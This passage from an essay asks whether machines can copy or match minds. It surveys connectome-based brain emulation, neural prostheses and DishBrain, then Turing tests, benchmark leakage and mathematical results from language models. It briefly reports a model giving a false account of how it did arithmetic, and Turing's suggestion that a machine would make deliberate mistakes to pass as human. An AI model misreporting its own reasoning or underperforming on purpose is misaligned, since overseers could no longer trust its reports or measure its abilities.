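Researchers have run models of small nervous systems on computers, and others have connected electronic parts to living neurons. This work tests parts of the materials step on real animals and tissue. Nobody has yet replaced enough of a person's brain with artificial neurons to find out whether colours would fade.

### How to copy a nervous system

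Copying a nervous system usually starts with its connectome, the map of its neurons and their connections. Technicians preserve an animal's brain chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Modellers then give every neuron and connection a mathematical rule. For neurons, this may be the leaky integrate-and-fire rule or a more detailed one that models the channels that let charged particles through the cell's surface. They then run the model and compare it with the living animal.

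The images don't show everything the rules require, such as the strength of a connection. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, therefore treat recordings from living brains as equally necessary. Researchers often make these recordings by giving neurons a protein that glows when the cell is active. They can use some recordings to help set the unknown numbers in the model and the rest to test it.

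If behaviour were the only test, models that work quite differently from the animal could pass. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. They therefore reserve the word "emulation" for models that produce the right outputs through the same internal causes as the original.

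### The worm that nobody has emulated

Forty years after John White and colleagues published the connectome of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* in 1986, nobody has a model that does everything the worm does. The worm is about a millimetre long and, with only 302 neurons, ought to be the easiest case. Mapping its connections took 15 years, much of it spent tracing neurons across printed photographs with coloured pens. White's team found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which connect cells electrically.

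One reason is that the map shows which neurons connect but not how they behave. Many of the worm's neurons send signals that vary smoothly in strength instead of firing all-or-nothing impulses. To measure a cell's electrical properties directly, an experimenter has to cut open an immobilised worm and study one or a few cells at a time, so most of the numbers a detailed model needs are missing. Recordings of many cells at once are still incomplete. One large set covers about 150 neurons in the head, in 16-minute sessions with fewer than two measurements a second.

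The worm also sends many signals that don't follow the wiring. It makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can carry signals between neurons with no direct connection. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons one at a time and watched how the others responded. Across the 23,433 pairs they measured, signals often took different routes from those the connectome predicted. So even one of the simplest nervous systems known has signals that, like Seth's example of nitric oxide, a wiring diagram doesn't capture. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm model yet includes neuropeptides.

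As many as 40 to 50 percent of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age. White's team had pieced together the 1986 map from several animals, so for decades modellers worked from a diagram that didn't exactly match any individual worm.

The models have improved all the same. OpenWorm, a project that began in 2011, produced a simulated worm that crawls, but signals travelled only from its nervous system to its body. In BAAIWorm, published in 2024, signals also travel from the body back to the nervous system. It models 136 neurons in detail and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does. Nobody had measured the real strengths of the connections between neurons, so its builders adjusted them until the model's activity resembled recordings. Another team trained neural networks on recordings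 from 284 worms. The networks could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds, and the team estimated that predicting about two minutes would require recordings from 8,400 worms.

The history of the worm shows that a wiring diagram alone is not enough to model its nervous system. The missing facts are ordinary ones, such as the strength of a synapse or the target of a neuropeptide, and experimenters know roughly how to find them. They have had the tools for only part of those forty years, since the method of activating worm neurons with light dates from 2005. Landgrebe and Smith might still cite the worm as evidence that nobody can model a complex system. A model's failure would be much stronger evidence against the materials step if researchers had first measured all these facts, but nobody has yet been able to run that test.

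### A working model of the fly's brain

The fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, but modellers have had more success with it in some ways than with the worm. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled 127,400 neurons from the adult fly's connectome. They used the connectome's count of the synapses between each pair of neurons, and software that predicted from images of the brain which chemical each neuron releases. The chemical determines whether a neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours.

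Each neuron in the model is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, like the single neuron in the case from physics and computation. If u is the neuron's voltage above rest in millivolts, g is the input it is receiving and t is the time in milliseconds, the rules are

du/dt = (g − u)/20 and dg/dt = −g/5.

When a neuron fires, it changes g in each neuron downstream by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between them, upwards if it is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory. A neuron fires when u reaches 7. For a neuron at rest that receives one burst of input through n excitatory synapses, the solution is

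u(t) = (0.275n/3)(e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5)).

This peaks after about 9 milliseconds at 0.043n millivolts, so about 162 synapses have to act together to make the neuron fire. Shiu and colleagues took the other numbers from earlier measurements and models. They could adjust only the 0.275, and they used the same value everywhere in the brain.

They began with feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's largest part. When the team made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, MN9 responded in every simulation. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random and repeated the test 100 times, MN9 responded strongly only once. The response evidently depended on the fly's actual wiring.

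In a harder test, the team compared the model with living flies. They used light to switch on 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and checked whether the proboscis moved.

| | Proboscis moved | Proboscis did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. But only 14 types moved the proboscis, so predicting "no movement" every time would have scored 87 percent. The model's positive predictions are better evidence of its accuracy. Of these, 10 out of 11 were correct, although the model missed 4 of the 14 types that did move it. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91 percent agreed with the experiments, or 84 percent without this set of 106.

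Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Other researchers had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to food with a little salt in it. The model predicted that these neurons would inhibit feeding, though too weakly to stop a fly from responding to very sweet food. Both predictions were correct. In the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly, and recordings from living flies confirmed this.

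The model's mistakes seem to come from its simplifications. Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, whereas real neurons often fire spontaneously. A cell type called Phantom makes a living fly extend its proboscis, probably by silencing another cell that inhibits the response. In the model that second cell was already silent, so Phantom had no effect. The model was also wrong about Usnea, a cell type that seems to rely on neuropeptides. The model leaves out gap junctions, the shapes of neurons and internal states such as hunger.

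This is the best evidence so far that a model at some level between atoms and behaviour could be both obtainable and good enough. The model ignores nearly everything about a living cell except its connections and whether it excites or inhibits other cells, yet it predicted things about real flies that nobody had known. For these circuits, at least, a fairly coarse description of what each neuron does seems to have been enough. But both circuits produce short, stereotyped responses to a stimulus. The model has no hunger and does not learn, and a fly needs both to get through a day. The chemistry it leaves out may matter much more for the rest of what flies do.

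### The fly with a virtual body

In March 2026 the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, cleans itself and eats, shown with a picture of the changing activity in its brain. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete brain emulation to a simulated body. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, went further, writing on social media, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

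The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The brain is essentially the 2024 model, whose first author, Philip Shiu, worked on the project. Other researchers had already built the body, which has 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program gives the brain model the fly's sensory input, runs the model, and reads the activity of a few neurons that carry signals out of the brain. Two of these neurons steer the fly, another sets its forward speed, and MN9 starts it feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons running from its brain to its nerve cord.

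These signals go to separate control programs, trained to imitate real flies, which work out how to move the legs. In an insect, neurons in the nerve cord do this, but Eon didn't model them. The team also chose by hand how strongly each signal should affect the body, and described the activity in the visual system as "somewhat 'decorative'" because it hardly influences what the simulated fly does.

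The main objection, made in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, is that a few lines of code could replace the brain. The video would look much the same if the code told the fly to groom when it was dusty, feed when it touched sugar and otherwise walk forward. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that the control programs hide errors, because they can turn even badly timed signals into a tidy step. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, wants modellers to compare activity inside the simulated brain with a real fly's, including activity in the internal compass that tracks the fly's heading. In Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and one of Eon's own advisers, also objects, saying he had told the company not to announce an upload without very good evidence.

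Eon could easily test how much the brain model contributes by shuffling its connection strengths, as Shiu and colleagues did in 2024, and seeing whether the virtual fly still finds its food. The company doesn't mention any such test in its account, and it says the results don't prove that a brain's structure is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour. The video therefore adds little to the 2024 model as evidence about copying brains. Connecting a brain model to a body is still useful engineering, and modellers will need it if they ever have a more complete brain model.

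### From a cubic millimetre to a human brain

Researchers have mapped only a small piece of the mouse brain in this detail. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of its brain. The piece contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before preserving the tissue, the group recorded activity from about 75,000 neurons there in 14 sessions of 80 minutes each, so modellers can compare the wiring with what the same cells did. The tracing is far from finished, and by January 2025 people had checked just over 1,700 of the long fibres that carry signals away from neurons.

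Another team modelled the same part of the brain without using its wiring. They trained an artificial neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from mice watching videos, and it learned to predict how individual neurons would respond to new videos. So a model's agreement with recordings doesn't prove that it has the right mechanism.

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as the fly's. The figures in the table come from Zanichelli and colleagues, except for the worm's count, which is the commonly cited one.

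| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped in full detail | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | All of it, in several worms | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain photographed, tracing unfinished | About 80 percent, roughly once a second |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain | Most of the brain, but without separating every cell |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 0.2 percent of the brain | About 1 million |
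| Human | About 86 billion | 0.00007 percent of the brain, mostly unchecked | Hundreds at most |

The largest sample of human brain mapped so far is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Its images take up 1,400 terabytes. Software found about 16,000 cells in the sample, but the first release included only 104 that experts had checked, and each took more than three and a half hours. At that rate, checking every neuron in a human brain would take about 150 million years of full-time work. Software is quickly taking over much of this work, and the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and the images would fill at least two billion terabytes.

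Computing power is a smaller obstacle than these figures might suggest. A Japanese team has already run a model with 68 billion neurons, a number comparable to that in a whole human brain. The model was based on the human cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, and each second of activity took nearly ten minutes to calculate. But it doesn't copy a real brain, because nobody has mapped the real connections and the team had to generate them from statistical rules.

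Recording is likely to remain the hardest part. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can pick out single active neurons only in the top millimetre or so, and Zanichelli and colleagues foresee no way to record every neuron even in a mouse. Modellers would have to learn from worms, fish and flies how to infer what a neuron does from its structure and chemistry, then apply this to mammals. They might also find that large brains need less detail. A commenter on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argued that each of a worm's neurons has its own job, but that neurons in a larger brain are more interchangeable, so small errors should matter less. Another replied that this is true only if the errors are independent. A tiny amount of LSD transforms a person's experience because it affects many neurons in the same way, and a model that left out an important chemical signal could similarly be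 wrong throughout the brain.

The second commenter seems right about the risk, which affects how we should interpret the results of any partial copy. When a model fails, the most likely explanation is that it lacks some detail, as the fly model lacked spontaneous firing, but that doesn't mean a computer couldn't supply the detail. When a model succeeds, it has enough detail for the behaviour tested, which in the fly's case was sticking out its proboscis.

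### Electronics in place of brain tissue

Hybrid machines, which combine living nerve tissue with artificial parts, offer another test of the materials step, because real neurons must be able to use the signals the artificial part sends them. Many of these devices only carry signals into or out of the brain, so the user's own brain still does all the thinking. Cochlear implants turn sound into electrical signals for the auditory nerve. The company Neuralink has made an implant with 1,024 electrodes that lets paralysed people move a cursor, and three of them had used it for more than 4,900 hours in total by 2025.

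The hippocampus, a region deep in the brain, helps to form new memories. One part of it, CA3, sends signals to another part, CA1. Theodore Berger and colleagues built a chip, called a hippocampal memory prosthesis, to do the work of this connection in rats. *Memory Prosthesis*, a 2019 review, describes the experiment. The rats had to remember which of two levers they had pressed and choose the other one after a delay. When the researchers chemically disabled the connection, the rats succeeded less than half the time. The chip then recorded impulses in CA3, predicted how CA1 would normally have responded, and stimulated CA1 in that pattern. The success rate rose to over 90 percent.

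For each neuron it predicts, the chip calculates

w = u + a + ε,

where u is the effect of recent impulses from CA3, a is the after-effect of the neuron's own last impulse, and ε is random noise. It predicts an impulse whenever w reaches a threshold. The engineers fitted the numbers to recordings of real activity and didn't try to copy the cells or synapses involved. Their model is therefore even further from the biology than the fly model, and CA1 could still use its output.

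This result is good evidence that a non-living device can do the work of one piece of brain tissue. But the chip only passed signals between two living regions during one well-practised task, while the rest of the rat's brain recognised the levers, learned the rule and made the choice. Someone could accept the result and still believe that only living tissue can do those other jobs, but they would have to explain what makes those jobs different.

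The patterns also seem to carry over from one animal to another. *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* (2013) reports that when firing patterns from trained rats were used to stimulate the same area in other rats, the recipients' performance improved. A prosthesis might therefore not need an exact model of the brain it goes into.

The results in people are weaker. A model of the same kind accurately predicted impulses in CA1 from those in CA3 in eight patients with epilepsy, according to the review *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*. Stimulation based on the model also worked significantly better than random stimulation of the same strength and frequency, so the pattern mattered. In a later experiment, reported in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2024), patients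 received fixed patterns of stimulation while they memorised images and were later tested on how well they recognised them. Memory changed significantly in 22.4 percent of the combinations of patient and image category, improving in roughly 15 percent and worsening in about 8 percent.

In these experiments the device added signals to a hippocampus that was still at least partly working. The prosthesis's developers write in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory* (2022) that a true device must replace the output of the hippocampus. The rat experiment came close to that for one connection. No human experiment has come that close yet, and the review *Advances in neuroprostheses* calls current work on memory "still largely exploratory".

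### Neurons that play Pong

DishBrain reverses the arrangement, since living cells learn and a computer provides their surroundings. Brett Kagan and his team reported the experiment in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022). They grew cortical neurons from mouse embryos, and others from human stem cells, on a chip covered with electrodes. *Playing Brains*, a paper on the ethics of the experiment, gives a count of about a million cells per chip.

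The computer ran a version of the arcade game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. It signalled the ball's position by stimulating one area of the culture, and it moved the paddle according to the activity in another. The neurons received a predictable signal after a hit and an unpredictable one after a miss. The team based this design on a theory that nervous systems act to make their inputs more predictable. If the theory is right, the neurons would gradually hit the ball more often, because hitting it avoided the unpredictable signals.

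The cultures showed what the team called "apparent learning" within five minutes of play, and the controls showed none. Further experiments suggested that the feedback was essential. The computer's role stayed the same throughout, so this is quite good evidence that something in the living cultures changed in response to the consequences of their activity.

The word "sentience" in the title is much harder to defend. It usually means the ability to feel, and better performance with a paddle is not evidence of feeling. Carboncopies Foundation lists the episode among cases of scientific sensationalism and says that the claims of sentience "don't hold water". This criticism of the word does not cast doubt on the change in performance.

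DishBrain is much less useful for the materials step than the rat prosthesis, because the living cells do the learning while the silicon passes signals back and forth. Bishop and Nasuto could accept the result, since it is what one would expect if learning depended on living matter. DishBrain does support a small part of the making step, because people arranged neurons in a way that never occurs in nature and got them to do something new without a brain or a body around them.

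A follow-up study, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025), compared how much cultures like these and deep reinforcement learning systems learn from a limited amount of experience. In deep reinforcement learning, an artificial neural network learns by trial and error. The study used both mouse and human cells to make it less likely that any effect came from one way of preparing them. Even if the living cells learn faster, the comparison can't show that learning requires them, because programs can learn to play Pong too.

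Other teams have used organoids, small balls of brain tissue grown from stem cells, in which neurons connect in three dimensions. In 2023 researchers at Indiana University turned recordings of eight people's vowel sounds into electrical pulses and sent them to an organoid. After training, the system identified the speaker about 78 percent of the time. An ordinary computer program had to interpret the organoid's responses, so it is harder to tell how much the tissue contributed. In 2025 Cortical Labs, the company behind DishBrain, began selling a computer that contains living human neurons. This makes such experiments easier to repeat but doesn't change what they can show about silicon.

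### Artificial neurons connected to living ones

The neuron-by-neuron thought experiment depends on an artificial neuron that can take its place among living ones. Engineers have built simple versions. *Advances in neuroprostheses* describes one by Gerasimova and colleagues, who made two electronic circuits that follow the FitzHugh–Nagumo equations,

dv/dt = v − v³/3 − w + I and dw/dt = ε(v + a − bw).

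Here v is a neuron's voltage, I is its input, and a, b and ε are constants. When the input is strong enough, v rises sharply. The slower quantity w then builds up and pulls v back down, roughly imitating a nerve impulse. The team linked the two circuits with a memristor, a component whose resistance depends on the current that has previously passed through it. The memristor served as a synapse, and the system's output signals produced electrical responses in living brain tissue.

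Searle's objection that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet is weaker here, because the circuit produces real voltages that affect real cells, as well as calculating what a neuron would do. But the result proves little, because living tissue responds to pulses from almost any electrode. A response alone doesn't show that the circuit was functioning as a neuron within the tissue.

An older experiment on lobster neurons is more convincing, because the signals went both ways. A small group of neurons drives rhythmic movements of the lobster's stomach by firing in bursts, and some of these neurons fire irregularly when they lose their normal connections. In 2000 Attila Szücs and colleagues built an electronic neuron that produced similar bursts and connected it to the living cells through an artificial synapse. When the electronic and living neurons synchronized, the normal rhythm came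 back.

Szücs's circuit replaced a missing neuron, and the neighbouring neurons behaved as they would have with a living one. The circuit released no chemicals and had no metabolism, so this particular rhythm can't depend on every cell in the network having those features. Cao says a replacement neuron must keep changing its connections. Szücs's circuit didn't have to, but a replacement for a neuron that stores memories probably would.

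## What AI systems that do not copy the brain show

The AI systems that do best at conversation and problem-solving contain no copies of neurons, and developers don't need to measure a brain to build them. A large language model is an artificial neural network. Each of its units multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and applies a simple rule to the total. Developers first train the network to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous collection of writing, adjusting billions of weights slightly as they go. They then train it to give answers that people like and to solve problems with checkable answers.

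These systems are therefore good evidence about how far non-living parts can match the results of thought, though they provide little evidence about copying brains. Whether a machine that matched those results would be thinking is a separate question.

### The imitation game

Turing first described the imitation game with three human players. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman who are out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to pass as the woman, and she tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He preferred this question to "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss.

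Typed messages in Turing's imitation game hide the players' bodies and voices, while the questions can cover almost any subject. In one of his examples, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he says later that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would give it away. He also admits that a machine might lose because it thinks very differently from a person, so losing would be little evidence that it can't think.

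Turing predicted that by about 2000, computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that this figure, often treated as the pass mark, comes from a separate forecast. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the forecast still allowed interrogators to do clearly better than chance.

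### Jefferson's objection

The British neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in a 1949 lecture that a machine could not equal a brain through its results alone. It would have to write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", not by putting symbols together at random, and know that it had written it. Jefferson thought a machine could easily signal pleasure or grief but could not feel them.

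Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same reasoning, each of us would have to doubt every mind but our own. We avoid this by the polite convention that everyone thinks. He then imagined an oral examination in which the examiner asks the machine why its sonnet compares someone to a summer's day rather than a winter's day. The machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine explains that the phrase means a typical one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could keep answering like this "an easy contrivance".

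The examination is a good answer to the charge that a machine merely repeats what it has stored, since teachers use the same method to catch pupils who have learned a poem by heart. It is a weaker answer to the charge that the machine feels nothing, because a language model learns from huge numbers of passages in which people describe their feelings. We should therefore expect it to write convincingly about grief whether or not it feels any. As with Siegfried's similar argument, the polite convention is also better supported for other people, because they have brains like ours. Turing accepted that consciousness was mysterious and said only that we need not solve the mystery to answer his question. That is true of a question about results, but Jefferson was asking whether the machine feels anything.

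### Machines that pass

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes experiments whose first results came out in 2025. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system, side by side, for up to five minutes. Both tried to seem human, and the interrogator then decided which was the person. The analysis covered 1,023 games.

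Some of the language models received only basic instructions and background information. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The study included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human. It also includes results from a later study with 15-minute games.

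| System | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26 | 47 | not tested |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | not tested |
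| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 17 |

A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score about 50 percent, and GPT-4.5 with the persona scored much higher. This is strong evidence against Descartes's prediction that no machine could find suitable replies to whatever people said to it. The results also show that Turing's figure of 70 percent was a low standard. ELIZA came close to meeting it, since Prolific interrogators identified the human correctly in only 73 percent of their games against it.

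The persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's success rate, from 36 to 73 percent overall, without changing the network. Jones and Bergen argue that a machine might fail for superficial reasons but could not succeed through tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than a real person. Passing does take skill, and a persona would not help ELIZA, which can't follow instructions. But much of that skill may be acting. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Some judged ELIZA to be the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Jones and Bergen also suggest that the test measures how human a machine seems, and only indirectly its intelligence.

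In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to do worse in Finnish because developers have much less Finnish text to train it on. In May 2026 they had 36 judges question ChatGPT 5.2 and another person, with no time limit. At the end, 17 judges were right about which was which, 16 were wrong and 3 were too unsure to count. Judges often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, but the model had learned to write it too, and they were right in only 2 of the 23 exchanges where they mentioned it. With so few games, the overall result is also compatible with judges being right about two-thirds of the time.

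Judges may fail to tell a machine's answers from a person's because the answers are alike or because the judges miss the differences. To separate these possibilities, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, collected written answers to questions about stories involving deception, irony and misunderstanding. People were only slightly better than chance at telling the human answer from GPT-5's. A simple statistical program, using features such as punctuation and typing errors, could separate the two with 92.5 percent accuracy, so GPT-5 had not fully matched human writing. But many of the differences, such as typing errors, had little to do with thinking.

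### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

The harder a problem is, the less likely a machine is to solve it by only imitating thought. FrontierMath Tier 4 began as 50 research-level mathematics problems that can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5 Pro once held the record with 13 percent. OpenAI reports a score of 98 percent for GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026.

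The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the problems and removed 7 others in June, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). That many errors are a good reason to be careful with any benchmark. But even if GPT-5 Pro had deserved credit for all 12 corrected problems, its score would have been below 50 percent, so the corrections can't account for most of the improvement.

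ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system can learn something new. The system must explore unfamiliar games without instructions, work out their rules and goals, and plan its moves (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). GPT-6 Astra has two very different scores on this test because its testers used two harnesses, which are the programs that show the model the state of the game and pass its moves back.

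According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, in which the model carries forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 percent with a "provider adapter", which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so it can reuse earlier work. The adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the standard run. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even when the testers set its reasoning effort to "none".

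OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which described a game where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's own harness. The higher scores seem a better guide to what the whole system can do, since a person who lost most of their working after every move would also play badly. But only the standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies. TNW criticised a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent, because Sol's score came from the standard harness.

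### Leaked answers and tuned scores

Landgrebe and Smith argue that developers have become good at improving benchmark scores without producing general intelligence. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems on which leading systems scored nearly 80 percent. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after examining 138 problems that a strong model often failed and finding serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. The company also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions without looking them up, which suggests the solutions were in their training data.

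In one test, researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. Some commercial models could guess the missing option, which is hard to explain unless the questions had leaked into their training data. A review of 55 studies found that no method of detecting such leaks works reliably in every situation.

Scores can also rise without any leak. On Chatbot Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. If a company tests ten equally good versions, and each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average.

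SWE-bench Pro was an attempt to do better, with longer programming tasks, some of which would take a professional hours or days, and private code that models are unlikely to have seen. Leading models scored about 23 percent when it appeared in 2025, while comparable models scored over 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith admit that some of this gap reflects harder tasks, so it doesn't measure the effect of leakage. Both figures come from models well behind the current ones.

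These are good reasons to distrust a single high score, but some of the faults lowered scores. Many of the flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected working programs. Landgrebe and Smith also accept that a broken test doesn't show that an ability is missing, and that models still improve, though less, on tests that resist leakage. They predict that tests built from constantly renewed, unseen material will show that machines can't cope with sequences of words or symbols absent from their training.

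FrontierMath allows a partial check for leakage, because OpenAI paid for it and has access to many of the problems and solutions, while Epoch AI keeps the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the 28 Tier 4 problems available to OpenAI and 55 percent of the 20 that were not. If leaked solutions had produced the score, we would expect the opposite. On the easier tiers, the model solved 52 percent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 percent of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, so a small effect is still possible. We also can't tell from this comparison whether leakage affected Astra.

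### Problems with no answer to leak

Open problems are a better test because nobody has found a solution that could leak. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed hundreds of problems. Epoch AI reports that a catalogue of them by the mathematician Thomas Bloom contains 1,217, of which 652 remain unsolved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 that were open in August 2026 and tested five AI systems on them, with a budget of $300 per problem. A system had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

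GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 open problems, or 3 percent. This is far below its 98 percent on Tier 4, but leakage is a much less plausible explanation for solving open problems than for a high score on problems with known answers. Lean also allows the solutions to be verified largely independently of the company, provided that the formal statements correctly express the original problems.

Lean cannot show that a proof is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but Bloom explained that the model had only found existing solutions he hadn't known about. Astra could also have found existing solutions to the two problems it solved. But Bloom had chosen this set for its interest and difficulty, and it would be surprising if he had overlooked published solutions to both.

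*Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem*, an online summary, reports that Will Brian, the mathematician who contributed the problem, confirmed GPT-5.4 Pro's solution. Three other models later solved it too. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks. The conjecture is that in any network that stays connected when any one link is cut, some collection of closed loops covers every link exactly twice. This is a company's claim about its own model, so it deserves less weight than a result that an outside mathematician or a proof checker has confirmed.

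Even a few confirmed solutions are difficult to reconcile with Landgrebe and Smith's prediction. A new, correct proof is a long sequence of symbols that was absent from the training data. It may combine familiar techniques, but so do most proofs by human mathematicians. Landgrebe and Smith could better defend their view by arguing that mathematics has explicit rules, so success there is weak evidence of how well machines can handle the changing situations of ordinary life. That would preserve part of their thesis, but they would have to concede that machines can match some of the results of difficult human reasoning.

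### Whether the processes are similar

A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, so we can learn little from it about the process that produced it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looked inside one of its models as it added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the total while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. Its explanation presumably came from what people write about arithmetic, not from observing its own working.

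Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked GPT-5 to tell human answers from AI answers. It did this better than people did, but its explanations only partly matched the features that predicted its choices. People's explanations matched theirs more closely. But psychologists have known since the 1970s that people, too, often give confident but false reasons for their choices. False explanations make asking a system how it thinks a poor way to find out, but they don't show that no thinking took place.

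Marcel Binz and colleagues tried to match human behaviour in much more detail. They further trained a Llama language model on more than ten million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, described in *Nature* in 2025, predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than psychologists' own models did in almost every experiment. It still predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task, for instance by replacing spaceships with magic carpets.

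Critics found differences between Centaur and people. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an instruction to always give the same answer, and Centaur often still predicted the original participants' choices. So it may have learned patterns in the data without following the task as a person would. A model can predict people's choices without having the limits and understanding that led to them.

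Matching a particular person is harder still. Wellyanto and colleagues cite work on "digital twins", language models given a person's answers to more than 500 questions. Across 164 further measures, the twins' answers correlated at only 0.20 with those of the people they represented, which is about 4 percent of the variation. Wellyanto and colleagues themselves used ten years of messages to build a chatbot to imitate a member of their team. Acquaintances chose the real person over the chatbot in 13 of 20 rounds, which does not show whether they could tell the two apart. Even a clear success would not have made the chatbot an emulation, for the reason Zanichelli and colleagues gave in their diary example.

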